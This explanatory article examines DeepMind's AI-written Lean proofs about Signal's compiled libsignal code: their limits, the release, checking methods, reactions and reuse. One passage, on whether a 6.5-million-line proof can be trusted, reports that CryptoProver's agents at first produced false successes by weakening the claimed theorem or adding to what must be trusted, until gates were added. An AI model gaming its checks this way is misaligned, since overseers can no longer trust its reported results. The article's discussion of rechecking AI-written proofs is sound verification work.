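Press reports differ on how much this showed. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a WIRED article reporting that the system identified the bugs and showed that the protocol "could not be formally verified". VPNLab and EconoTimes report a stronger result, a proof that the faulty versions were insecure.

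A security theorem has the form "for every run r of the program, r is safe". If the agents try to prove this and fail, the program may be faulty, or the theorem may be true and the agents weren't good enough or ran out of time. To prove the theorem false, they have to prove that "there is a run r that is not safe". Similarly, we learn little about a large number from failing to prove that it is prime, but finding a factor proves that it isn't.

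The theorems that the faulty versions violated were symbolic, so the failures did not depend on any weakness in the encryption.

The test is good evidence that the specifications are not empty, because an empty specification would also have been true of the faulty versions. It is weaker evidence that they would catch other kinds of errors, because the team already knew about both bugs, and two bugs are too few to estimate what proportion of possible mistakes the specifications would catch. Some mistakes, such as losing a message, would not violate the properties in the table.

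Antipov reports that the agents found 15 gaps and mistakes in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, none of them in Signal's current code. A gap in a proof does not make its conclusion false. People who write proofs by hand often leave out steps that seem obvious, but Lean requires every step.

### Four weeks of work

The project took four weeks, and according to Antipov, five people directed the agents. The technical report gives a total of about 6.5 million lines of Lean, or more than 200,000 a day. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower total of "over three million lines." Either total is far more than five people could have written or even read in four weeks.

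VPNLab notes that the work built partly on earlier formal verification of Signal that people did without AI, so four weeks is not a fair estimate of how long it would take to verify a protocol that nobody had studied before. Researchers had already spent more than a decade working out what Signal's protocol should guarantee and under which conditions.

The number of people is also a poor measure of the total cost, since the agents did most of the work. Google has not disclosed what the computing cost, but told WIRED that the method is computationally demanding. Chaudhuri said there was still "a long distance to go" before the team could apply it to all the world's software. CryptoProver can verify a cryptographic library in hours once it has the descriptions of the public functions and a collection of trusted facts. But its task is much narrower, because it proves that source code computes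 the right results and does not connect machine code to the security of a protocol.

### What the proofs leave out

DeepMind did not verify the Android and iOS apps. Chaudhuri and colleagues expect their results to carry over to an app only if it runs the protocol code unchanged. Even then, an app could make messages insecure even if the library is correct, for instance by writing decrypted messages to a log file or continuing after libsignal reports an invalid signature.

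The exclusion of key generation matters because everything else depends on that step. If Alice's phone produced predictable random numbers, Mallory could calculate her private keys and read the messages, even if the code that followed did exactly what the theorems require.

The proofs cover conversations between two people who each use one device. The team left group chats for future work. The proofs do not cover Signal on several devices, so they do not conflict with the known counterexample involving Sesame. Antipov mentions a way for an outsider to link their own device to someone's protected chat without breaking any encryption.

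DeepMind also did not examine how users find out whether they have the right identity key. Signal added an automatic key check in August 2026, but AlphaProof Code did not test whether the check works in the finished app.

Side channels are out of scope as well, including leaks through timing and power use.

As VPNLab points out, the work did not cover WhatsApp's software either, although the technology site 9to5Mac ran the headline "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure".

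## What DeepMind released and how outsiders can check it

### The release of 10 November

DeepMind put the proofs online on 10 November 2026, the day it announced them. The announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri appeared at 12:00 UTC, and DeepMind edited it a little over an hour later. The technical report has the same date and links to the GitHub repository google-deepmind/code-verification. VPNLab directed readers there the same day. Schneier wrote about the work a week later, linking to the announcement and a PDF of the report, and mentioned no corrections.

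The Signal proofs are in the code-verification repository, which DeepMind's own report links to. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security specifications* (2026) wrongly gives the repository as alphaproof-nexus-results, which belongs to AlphaProof Nexus, an earlier DeepMind project on mathematics. Its link to the "technical paper" leads to formal-conjectures, DeepMind's collection of unsolved mathematical problems in Lean.

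Chaudhuri and colleagues call their release their "Lean development". Lean can check a theorem only if it has every definition the theorem uses, so a complete development must include the specifications and the processor description as well as the proofs.

| Part of the project | Public? |
|---|---|
| Specifications, including the theorems | Yes |
| Description of the AArch64 instructions | Yes |
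| Proofs | Yes |
| Technical report | Yes, as a web page and a PDF |
| AlphaProof Code's agents and their prompts | Not in the release DeepMind described |
| Weights of Gemini 4 Carbon, the model that wrote the proofs | No |
| Computing cost | No |

The theorems concern one particular sequence of about 140,000 instructions, so the development also has to contain those instructions in some form. The report documents the development, with sections on the trusted computing base and what the proofs guarantee about the compiled program, and appendices on the protocol and both kinds of proof.

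Newzroom dot Africa calls the material open source, and EconoTimes reports that DeepMind released it for public use, but neither names a licence. Checking the proofs only requires access to the files, but anyone who wants to copy the specifications into another project needs to know what the licence permits.

### What DeepMind kept

DeepMind released AlphaProof Code's output but did not announce a release of AlphaProof Code itself. Antipov notes that DeepMind has not announced a commercial launch either. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models private and publishes a separate family of open models, Gemma. DeepMind could not have released Claude Opus 5.5, which helped with the specifications, because it belongs to Anthropic.

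DeepMind reportedly did the same with AlphaProof Nexus earlier in 2026, publishing the proofs without the framework's code. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), whose authors include Chaudhuri, reports that the most capable agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences.

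That paper gives outsiders some idea of how much the missing framework mattered. The researchers also tried a basic agent, in which a language model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model tries again. This agent solved the same Erdős problems, although it cost more on the hardest ones. Someone without DeepMind's code could build a similar agent, but it is much less clear whether it could prove theorems about 140,000 machine instructions.

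Without the agents, outsiders can still check the theorems, but they can't confirm from the files that the project took four weeks or that the agents wrote the proofs on their own, and they can't tell how many attempts failed. They also can't run the same agents on the next version of libsignal.

### Three totals and two percentages

DeepMind has given three different totals for the length of the proofs. The text of the announcement, which Schneier quotes, gives "over six million lines", and the technical report gives a consistent figure of about 6.5 million. The short description that DeepMind attached to the announcement for search engines and social media gives "over three million". Newzroom dot Africa was already reporting six million on the first day. DeepMind has not explained the lower number. One guess is that it was left over from a draft written before the agents had finished.

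The 26,000 trusted lines are 0.4% of the 6.5 million lines of proof. They differ from the 1% that AlphaProof Code's agents flagged during an audit for human review. Someone who read only the flagged material could miss a mistake in an unflagged trusted line.

### What a skeptic has to run

A person can recheck the proofs without understanding Signal, because a computer does nearly all the work. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows how this works for another very large proof written by AI. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Sutherland ran most of the checks with the AI agent Claude Code on 20 November, the day of the announcement. The same steps apply to the Signal proofs:

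1. **Compile everything.** The Riemann proof consists of 175,187 modules, or separate Lean files, and all of them compiled without errors.
2. **List the axioms.** A Lean command prints every axiom that a theorem depends on. The five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.
3. **Check the libraries.** Sutherland compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, in case someone had altered a definition.
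4. **Use other kernels.** He had independently written kernels check the proof again.
5. **Compare the statements.** A program confirmed that the five theorems matched a separate file stating what the proof was supposed to show.

The second step catches the crudest shortcut, which is to skip part of a proof. Lean can still compile a file with such a gap, giving a warning, but the gap appears in the list as an extra axiom. A step that relies on the result of running a compiled program also appears as an extra axiom. Such a step may be sound, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted computing base, which would be awkward in a project that set out to avoid trusting a compiler.

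The list does not show assumptions that are part of the theorem itself. A theorem such as "if this Diffie-Hellman problem is hard, then the messages are secret" can be proved without unusual axioms, because the assumption comes after the "if". A person has to read the theorem to find it.

Lean 4.35.0 automates the fourth step with a command called `lake check`, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The command exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox, which limits what the project can do to the computer. The sandbox is a sensible precaution with a stranger's files because Lean code can run programs while it compiles. The `--paranoid` option also runs four other kernels. Projects that use an older version of Lean may need separate checking tools, like the ones Sutherland used on version 4.33.1.

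One of the four kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, so it cannot accept a proof of a false statement such as 0 = 1. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, the translator that Signal Shot also relies on, to prove that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share a bug that would cause both versions to make the same mistake.

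These checks can be quick. According to de Moura, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads in parallel. Nanoda, another of the four, took just under 28 minutes on the Riemann proof. Signal's checking time is hard to estimate from its 6.5 million lines, because one line of Lean may stand for a trivial step or a long calculation. The coverage of the Signal release gives neither a checking time nor the hardware required.

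It also names nobody outside Google who has rebuilt the proofs. Publishing a proof does not guarantee that anyone will run these tests. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In November, Xena noted that in many cases nobody had yet tested the code systematically. The Riemann hypothesis result was checked within hours, but the hypothesis was one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

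### What a skeptic has to read

Signal differs most from the Riemann hypothesis at the fifth step. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the hypothesis says, and they can state it in a few lines. There is no agreed statement of what it means for Signal's machine code to be secure, so DeepMind's team wrote its own with the help of AI. People have to judge whether that statement describes the security that Signal's users expect.

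A specialist who reads 100 lines of Lean an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half weeks of full-time work, to read the 26,000 trusted lines, and more than 30 years to read the full 6.5 million. A small group could realistically read the trusted lines, although its members would need to know cryptography, ARM processors and Lean.

To understand what the final theorems prove, a reader has to follow each term back to its definition. For example, "Mallory does not learn the key" could refer to an attacker who can alter messages or to one who can only listen. Lean also lets users define their own notation, so a familiar symbol may not have its usual meaning.

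Outsiders can also check whether anything can satisfy a theorem's conditions. A theorem about every session that has ended but never begun would be true whatever its conclusion, since there are no such sessions. One way to rule this out is to find an actual run of the program that meets all the conditions.

DeepMind did something close to this in its test with the two old bugs. To prove that a faulty version violates a theorem, the agents need a run that meets the theorem's conditions but not its conclusion. So the conditions of the theorems that the bugs violated can be met, at least in the faulty versions. But both bugs violated symbolic theorems, so the test doesn't show the same for the computational theorems, and a reader with limited time could start with those.

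The description of the processor needs a different kind of review. Suppose it left out the rule that a 64-bit register drops any bits that do not fit. Adding 1 to the largest number a register can hold would then give 2⁶⁴ in the description, but 0 on a real phone. A proof might show that the program always rejects a message that is too long, while on the phone the length would wrap around to a small number and pass the check.

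People can test this part as well as read it, by running an instruction on a real ARM processor with many different inputs and comparing the results with the description. The verified program contains 140,000 instructions, but many of them repeat the same few kinds, such as adding two registers or loading a value from memory. Testing can't cover every input, but it is good at catching missing rules.

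### Matching the proofs to Signal's code

Lean can't verify where the machine code came from. An outsider could check that it is Signal's by compiling libsignal 0.105.4 together with the harness, libsignal-cli, and comparing the result with the instructions in the proofs.

Getting an identical file requires the harness's source code, the exact version and settings of the Rust compiler, and the same versions of any outside libraries. If any of these differs, the compiler may choose different instructions or reorder them, even though the program does the same thing. An exact match would therefore be strong evidence that DeepMind verified Signal's published code, but a mismatch would prove little until someone finds the cause.

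The harness deserves a careful reading because the proofs cover only the libsignal behavior it can trigger. For example, if Signal's server has run out of Bob's one-time prekeys when Alice first writes to him, the handshake leaves out DH4. If the harness always supplied a one-time prekey, the theorems could be true of every run of the verified program and still not cover that handshake.

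## How Signal, cryptographers and formal-methods researchers responded

### Praise from Signal

Signal employees gave DeepMind feedback on its method, according to Schock's 2026 article *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung* on the German site SmartHome Kompass. VPNLab reports that Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer and a co-author of the PQXDH specification, said the work "gives us even greater confidence" in the privacy guarantees of Signal's code. Signal had already worked with outside researchers on proofs about PQXDH and SPQR. It does not appear to have published anything of its own about DeepMind's result.

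Kret offered praise but did not commit Signal to using the proofs. Signal did adopt the earlier F* proofs about SPQR. It keeps them in SPQR's code repository, as Bhargavan notes, and reruns them after every change. DeepMind's proofs concern only version 0.105.4 of libsignal, and the library changes quickly. Said and colleagues list version 0.88.1 in a paper that appeared two months before DeepMind's release. If Signal wanted to rely on DeepMind's theorems as it relies on the SPQR proofs, someone would have to update them for every libsignal release.

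That would probably be harder than it is for SPQR. A small change to the Rust code may cause the compiler to use different registers or move other functions to new addresses, so a proof about machine code can fail in places far from the change.

In a passage that Schneier quotes, WIRED described the work as "further independent validation" of the cryptography. Signal did not write the proofs, but it commented on the method, and Google has an interest in a good result because Google Messages uses the Signal protocol. The proof-checking kernel would reject a false proof from either company, but the companies could influence what the specification requires, so outsiders need to read it.

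### The partners in Signal Shot

Signal Shot had started less than seven months earlier with the similar goal of using Lean to connect the protocol's security to Signal's code. Its other two partners, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, do not appear to have commented publicly on DeepMind's result, and neither does Rolfe Schmidt, who represents Signal in the project.

People around the project had expected AI to do much of the proving. In the week of the launch, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *Software Verification in Lean* about the opportunities that AI-assisted proofs were opening up for cryptographic applications, and described Signal Shot as a challenge to the community. The partners planned to work in public, one function at a time. Tegmark and his colleagues presented an interactive map showing which functions depend on which and how far each has been verified, along with a public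 task list for contributors. De Moura had recommended Lean partly because no single company controls it. DeepMind, by contrast, published a finished set of proofs that its private agents had written.

The two groups have close ties. Kohli and Chaudhuri help steer CSLib, one of the libraries that Signal Shot relies on. The Lean FRO developed SymM, its framework for verifying large programs, after a Lean hackathon at Google in December 2025.

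Signal Shot is still useful after DeepMind's result. A proof about Rust source code can apply to Signal on Android phones, iPhones and desktop computers, as long as each compiler translates the code correctly. DeepMind's theorems do not depend on the compiler, but they apply to only one compiled file. Signal Shot also aims to cover session management and to produce proofs that people can read and maintain.

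### Outside experts and commenters

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who has written about security for decades, is the best-known outsider to have commented. In a blog post on 17 November, he wrote, "This seems like a good thing." The rest of the post consists of links and quotations, including WIRED's description of the work as a "landmark development" for both cryptography and AI. Schneier did not say that he had examined the proofs.

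Detailed comments from other cryptographers and from verification researchers are hard to find. VPNLab and EconoTimes quote or paraphrase only people at Google and Signal, not the researchers best placed to judge the specifications, such as those who had already verified parts of Signal. Much of the informed criticism therefore comes from papers and posts about the same kind of work published before the release.

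Software developers reacted faster. A discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, drew 182 comments within about 18 hours, according to *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026). Ganglani, a blogger who writes about AI, reports that the sharpest commenters focused on the gap between what the proofs cover and what DeepMind's marketing implied. He calls the work a genuine step forward but warns against taking it as proof that Signal has no bugs. For example, a program could satisfy all of DeepMind's theorems and still crash, because a crash does not reveal a message.

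### Headlines about WhatsApp

Some news outlets claimed much more than the theorems prove. The day after the release, the Telugu-language outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) told readers in a headline that their WhatsApp chats were safe and that DeepMind had proved it. The headline did not mention Signal. 9to5Mac named both apps in its headline and called their encryption secure.

The Brazilian site TecStudio published *Google DeepMind verifica segurança do protocolo usado por WhatsApp e Signal* (2026) ("Google DeepMind verifies the security of the protocol used by WhatsApp and Signal"). The headline is accurate, since WhatsApp does use the Signal protocol, but a reader could easily conclude that DeepMind had checked WhatsApp.

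DeepMind's wording contributed to the confusion. Kohli and Chaudhuri titled their announcement "Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini", and two weeks later Ferreira (2026) repeated the word "protocol" in the Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Other researchers had already verified the protocol's design, and DeepMind's advance was to verify code. A proof about one company's code does not apply to every app that uses the protocol.

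VPNLab concludes that the proofs contain nothing new about WhatsApp. That is slightly too strong in principle, because a proof that a design is secure applies to any app that follows the same design. But Said and colleagues compared Signal with WhatsApp Web and found that their designs differ.

Several early reports explained the proofs' limits plainly, although Ganglani complained that almost none did. On the day of the announcement, VPNLab listed what DeepMind had not verified. Antipov put the remaining security questions in his headline the next day, and EconoTimes used the words "Compiled Signal Harness" in its headline. Ganglani himself slightly overstates the proof's scope. He writes that it covers one specific library, but the theorems cover only the parts of libsignal that the harness uses.

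### A proof of the wrong statement

Ganglani's main technical point is that everything depends on the specification. Verification specialists had made the same argument about AI-written proofs before the release. In September, *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) responded to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe a software kit formally in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Some readers concluded that anyone could now verify software with a prompt, while others dismissed the exercise.

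Tolmach and Klaus, writing for Runtime Verification, disagreed with both groups. They accepted that the bugs were real and that the method was an excellent way to find them. But a checked proof applies only to its own model of the program and specification, so it may not establish that the program itself is correct. They argued that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to model and what to require.

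DeepMind dealt with much of the modeling problem by working from the machine code, so its agents did not have to write a simplified version of libsignal that might differ from the real one. They still needed a correct description of the processor, and the problem of choosing the right requirements remains.

Authenticity is a good example, because several different specifications could reasonably have that name. Suppose that Bob's phone has accepted a message as coming from Alice:

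| What the specification requires | An attack it would allow |
|---|---|
| Alice sent the message | Alice sends "you're fired" to Mallory, who gets Bob's phone to accept it |
| Alice sent the message to Bob | Mallory records a genuine message, and Bob's phone accepts it again the next day |
| Alice sent the message to Bob, and his phone accepts it no more often than she sent it | Neither of these |

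Lean would accept a valid proof of any of the three. A reviewer who was not thinking about replayed messages could read the second and find nothing wrong.

DeepMind responds to this objection that people reviewed every specification and that the system proved two restored bugs to be violations. Publication also lets others look for requirements that the reviewers missed. None of this guarantees that the specifications are complete, but a weak specification does less damage here than in a project where AI also writes the program. Because DeepMind did not change Signal's code, a specification that is too weak leaves Signal as secure as it was before, though the theorem is less informative than people thought.

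When AI writes the program, a mistake in the specification can end up in the product. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents writing security software in a language designed for verification. Besides proofs, it therefore requires the agents' programs to give the right answers to standard test cases, exchange data with independently written software such as OpenSSL, and pass tests for timing leaks. The paper concludes that no single check is enough. Apple reached a similar conclusion about its own cryptographic code and, CyberScoop reports, still relies on conventional testing alongside formal verification.

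### Who will read 6.5 million lines?

Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, asked who would read the whole proof or be able to take it in. He estimated that a paperback has about 10,000 lines, which makes the proof as long as 650 paperbacks.

The reply is that the kernel checks every step, so people only have to read the 26,000 trusted lines.

Robinson also worried that language models do badly on problems unlike those in their training data. This weakness mostly does no harm in a proof, because an agent that doesn't understand the problem will write steps that the kernel rejects. It matters more for the specifications, which AI models helped to write, because the kernel can't check whether a specification is correct.

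The reply holds only if the checking process has no loopholes. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* reports that CryptoProver, which verifies Rust source code with a different checker, at first produced some false successes. Its developers added tests, called gates, that reject a proof if the agent has weakened the claim or added to what users have to trust. They acknowledge that the gates stop only the kinds of cheating they anticipated. The same limit applies to any such system, including AlphaProof Code, so outsiders have good reason to repeat the checks with tools that DeepMind did not build.

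Length can also make a correct proof harder to understand and repair. Mathematicians often read a proof to learn why a theorem is true, and programmers may need to repair one when the code changes. CryptoProver's agents organized their proofs differently from the human-written ones for the same code, so someone who knows the standard argument may not recognize it. In its June talk, the Lean FRO argued for better tactics, commands that carry out many proof steps at once. Better tactics make proofs shorter, and the speaker expected compact proofs to be better training material for the next generation of AI provers.

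### Does the proof assume perfect cryptography?

DeepMind's symbolic theorem about handshake secrecy treats encryption as unbreakable, an assumption that critics of formal verification often point out. The computational theorems about the messages do not rely on it.

A simple example shows the difference. Suppose that a computational theorem limits an attacker's advantage to

Adv ≤ N × ε

where N is the number of conversations and ε is the attacker's chance of breaking one building block. These numbers are invented, but if N is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, and ε is 2⁻¹²⁸, the advantage is at most 2⁻⁸⁸. That is less than one in a hundred million billion billion. Now suppose that someone discovers a better attack on the building block and ε rises to 2⁻³⁰. The limit becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Since an advantage can never be more than ½, the theorem is still true but no longer gives any protection.

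A computational theorem still depends on strong building blocks, but it shows how strong they have to be. A symbolic theorem has no ε to adjust, because it assumes the attacker can't break the encryption at all.

The objection therefore applies to the handshake theorem, so the proof of how well Signal's code resists attacks by a future quantum computer is the less detailed kind.

### The harness, the app and the phone

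No Signal user runs DeepMind's harness. A theorem about the harness does not apply to the Android app, even if both contain the same version of libsignal, because the compiler produces different machine code for each.

The proofs are still strong evidence about the Rust code that the harness and the Android app share. If this code had a logical error that broke forward secrecy, in a function that the harness uses, the compiled harness would almost certainly have the same error, and the agents could not have proved the theorem. But the proofs can't rule out a compiler error that occurs only in the Android version, or a mistake in the app's own code.

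An app can also follow the protocol correctly and still fail to keep its users' messages private. Said and colleagues cite a news report about a member of Donald Trump's cabinet who used a less secure imitation of Signal. Such an app could encrypt each message correctly and still keep a readable copy.

Said and colleagues also cite Code Verify, a browser extension that Meta introduced in 2022 to check that a website's code is authentic. Such a tool can show that a user has received the code the company published, but not that the code is correct. DeepMind's proofs can show that code is correct but not that a user has received it, so users would benefit from both.

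Several comments on Schneier's post were about the security of the phone itself. One commenter, JG6, wrote that encryption without a secure device is worse than nothing. Robinson agreed, and argued that one secure component can do harm if it makes people trust an insecure system. He alleged, without giving evidence, that Apple, Google and Microsoft have built unavoidable scanning of messages into their operating systems. DeepMind's theorems do not rule out an operating system reading messages from the screen.

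JG6's conclusion goes too far, though. End-to-end encryption means an attacker has to break into phones, rather than read everybody's messages by controlling the server. Post-compromise security then limits how long a single theft of keys stays useful, but it doesn't help while the attacker still controls the phone.

Robinson prefers encrypting messages on a separate device with no network connection, or even with pencil and paper. He concedes that few people would put up with the inconvenience.

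If Alice has the wrong identity key for Bob, their conversation is not protected even when both phones are secure. Symbolic Software's checks all failed in that situation, which it calls the expected result. Neither a ratchet nor a proof about the ratchet's code can fix this problem.

### The cost of verifying other software

The commenter Rontea called the four weeks impressive, but expected the real challenge to be full applications and larger codebases. DeepMind doesn't disagree, and Chaudhuri was cautious about when the team could apply the method widely.

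Another commenter, dsanford0, was more optimistic and argued that many programs are "fairly simple finite-state machines", which should be easy to verify. A finite-state machine is always in one of a limited number of states, like a traffic light. If there are few enough states, a computer can check each one. But a messenger's behavior depends on messages that an attacker may have altered and on keys, and a single 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many to check one by one.

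Even simplified models can be too large to search. Verifpal, Symbolic Software's analysis tool, tests a protocol by replacing values in messages with others the attacker knows. The number of combinations grows so fast that earlier versions of Verifpal never finished analyzing a model of Signal with only three messages. A proof in Lean avoids the search by reasoning about all the cases together, but a person or an agent has to find the argument.

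The best reply to the objection about cost is to compare the computing bill with the cost of human labor. According to Schock, DeepMind says that this kind of task used to take teams of experts years. For a library that protects the messages of everyone who uses Signal, even a large computing bill would be small per person. The argument is weaker for software that has few users or that changes every week and needs new proofs each time. Without a figure from Google, outsiders can't work out when the method is worth the money.

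### Was DeepMind first?

DeepMind's claim to be first has appeared in two versions. According to VPNLab, DeepMind says nobody had ever formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol, with or without AI. In their technical report, Chaudhuri and colleagues make the narrower claim that their proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

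The broader version is hard to defend because Signal and Cryspen had already formally verified parts of an implementation in 2025. They proved that the core of SPQR's code never panics and that some of its functions compute the right results, although these proofs do not show that messages stay secret.

Researchers had also verified machine-level cryptographic code many times, but mostly for single algorithms. *Vale* (Bond, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2017) presented a way to verify fast cryptographic code in assembly language, which corresponds almost directly to machine code. By May 2026, Amazon Web Services (2026) had 36 such proofs for ML-KEM and 27 for ML-DSA, using mathematical descriptions of both ARM and Intel-type processors. These proofs also show that the code's timing does not depend on secrets, which DeepMind's proofs do not cover. Microsoft verified Rust code for ML-KEM and the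 hash function SHA-3 with help from AI agents. But a messenger can still be insecure even if its ML-KEM code is correct.

In *A Formal Analysis of the iMessage PQ3 Messaging Protocol*, Basin, Linker and Sasse used Tamarin to prove detailed security properties of Apple's very widely used quantum-resistant protocol for iMessage. They modeled the design of the complete protocol but did not verify its code.

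Project Everest came closer. Microsoft Research, Inria and several universities started it in 2016 to build verified software for secure web connections, which use TLS, one of the world's most widely deployed protocols. The project built on miTLS, a TLS implementation whose developers had proved security properties of its code. In 2017, project members published a verified implementation of the part of TLS 1.3 that encrypts data.

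Everest is a counterexample to the claim as VPNLab reports it, because there "widely deployed" describes the protocol. In the technical report, "widely used" describes the implementation, and Everest doesn't contradict that version because most web traffic goes through other TLS software. Everest's researchers also wrote their code so that they could verify it, while DeepMind took code that Signal's engineers had written for their own purposes.

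The same distinction applies to the JavaScript version of Signal's protocol that Kobeissi, Bhargavan and Blanchet verified in 2017. Their code was part of Cryptocat, a messenger that people could download. But Cryptocat was never widely used, and the researchers wrote the code with verification in mind.

CryptoBap is the most serious challenge to the narrower claim. Nasrabadi presents it as a framework for verifying security properties directly in the machine code of protocol implementations. It supports ARMv8, the family of processor designs that introduced AArch64. CryptoBap follows the paths a compiled program can take, using symbols in place of actual keys and messages, and builds a model of the protocol from those paths. ProVerif or CryptoVerif then checks the model. Its case studies included TinySSH, a small program for secure remote login, and the handshake of WireGuard, a popular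 protocol for private networks.

DeepMind was not the first to prove security properties of a protocol's machine code, and CryptoBap also did not need programmers to rewrite their code. But CryptoBap's users have to trust several tools and the translations between them, while a single kernel can check the proofs by DeepMind's agents from the instructions up to the theorem. DeepMind also proved properties of a whole conversation, including recovery after a theft. Whether DeepMind was first in the sense that Chaudhuri and colleagues intend depends mainly on whether the WireGuard code counts as a widely used implementation and how much of it the CryptoBap analysis covered.

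The words "unmodified" and "widely used" need the same care when applied to DeepMind's own work. They are true of libsignal but not of the program that the theorems are about, because DeepMind's team compiled the library into a harness that no one uses to send messages.

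## Reuse of the proofs since the release

### The first 26 days

DeepMind's researchers released their specifications and proofs "to aid other formal verification work", according to the WIRED article that Schneier quotes. By 6 December 2026, 26 days after the release, nobody appears to have announced such a use, either in a published paper or in a project on another protocol. DeepMind itself needed four weeks to produce the proofs, so outsiders have had very little time to understand the 6.5 million lines of Lean and build on them.

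Signal has praised the work but has not said that it will use the proofs on new versions of libsignal. The partners in Signal Shot have not announced any change to their plan. In the stages Tegmark and his colleagues presented in April, the partners write their own models of PQXDH, the Double Ratchet and SPQR, and DeepMind's definitions would help them most with those models. The general parts of the release would fit well in CSLib, the shared Lean library for computer science, but nobody has announced a contribution.

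Google could also apply the work to its own messenger, Google Messages, and three of the nine people who wrote the technical report work at Google outside DeepMind. Google has not announced such a project either.

Small experiments may still exist, since a researcher who copied the repository and changed a few definitions would have no reason to announce it publicly. The number of copies, which GitHub calls forks, would not show whether such experiments exist, because anyone can make a fork with one click and never change it.

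Verified Garbage (2026), the project that looks most like reuse, is a parallel effort. Long-time maintainers of widely used cryptographic libraries announced it on 28 November. It is an experimental library that language models wrote entirely in assembly code. The models also proved in Lean that the code computes the right results and that its timing does not depend on secrets. These proofs required a Lean description of ARM64 (also called AArch64). DeepMind had published one 18 days earlier, but the developers produced their own, along with descriptions of five other instruction sets. They single out Amazon's s2n-bignum library and a few others as inspirations, but not DeepMind's work. Their library covers every algorithm in a popular Python cryptography package, so they had probably started well before DeepMind's release.

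Other groups had published proofs about compiled programs a few weeks before DeepMind did. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. On 30 October, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof that covers the entire execution of a Linux program for x86 processors. A new machine-code proof in 2027 could therefore be independent of DeepMind's work, and a project that imports DeepMind's files would be better evidence of reuse.

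### What another project could take

The release has four main parts, and they differ in how far they depend on Signal, on ARM processors and on the one program that DeepMind compiled:

| Part | For another messenger | For another processor | For another ARM program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of AArch64 | Useful on ARM phones | Not useful | Useful |
| Definitions of security | Partly useful | Useful | Useful only if it needs the same properties |
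| Model of the Signal protocol | Useful only if it uses that protocol | Useful | Useful only if it uses that protocol |
| Proofs about the 140,000 instructions | Mostly not useful | Mostly not useful | Mostly not useful |

The description of AArch64 has the widest use because the rule for adding two registers is the same in a messenger, a web browser or a heart monitor. But a new program may contain instructions that the harness does not, and someone would have to check that the description covers them. A project that wanted proofs about timing, like those in Verified Garbage, would also need to describe what each instruction's timing reveals. DeepMind did not need this because it left out side channels.

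Each processor needs its own description. Leip writes that x86 is notably harder to model than a design such as RISC-V, though far more computers use x86. Lean already has Kraken, a model of 64-bit x86 that began after the Lean hackathon at Google in December 2025. The Lean FRO says Kraken is meant for sequential programs that compute with common registers and memory. A new processor description would also join the trusted computing base, so people would have to review and test it from the beginning.

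Security definitions can be reused on a different processor without change, because forward secrecy means the same thing on a phone and a laptop. Reusing them for a different messenger takes more care. In the example of Alice's stolen keys, the rules of the Double Ratchet determined that the conversation recovered at message 65. A conversation on a messenger that changes its keys less often would recover later, and the theorem for that messenger would have to allow for the delay. Group chats would need new definitions, since an attacker might be a former member.

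The choice of proof language can also make reuse harder. CyberScoop reports that Apple verified its cryptographic code by translating it into a language called Cryptol and then into the proof assistant Isabelle. If Apple wanted to extend that work to all of iMessage, its engineers could borrow DeepMind's ideas but would have to rewrite the Lean definitions in Isabelle.

WhatsApp seems the best candidate for reusing the protocol model because it runs a modified copy of libsignal. Before WhatsApp's engineers could prove that their code follows the model, they would still have to update the model to include the differences that Said and colleagues found.

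A messenger with its own protocol might do better to start from a library designed for many protocols. LeanDY, the library by Jeanteur and colleagues, separates the general part of a symbolic proof from the part that concerns one protocol. The library supplies the attacker, the network, the storage and the perfect cryptography. Its user then works in three steps:

1. Describe the protocol as a series of message exchanges, and give each value a label that says who may know it. Bob's private key, for example, is private to Bob and becomes public if Mallory compromises him.
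2. Show for each exchange separately that everything sent over the network has the label "public". LeanDY combines these results into a statement about every possible run.
3. Prove that this statement implies the security property, such as the secrecy of Alice's message.

LeanDY automates much of the second step. It would not give a messenger computational proofs, though, or any connection to machine code.

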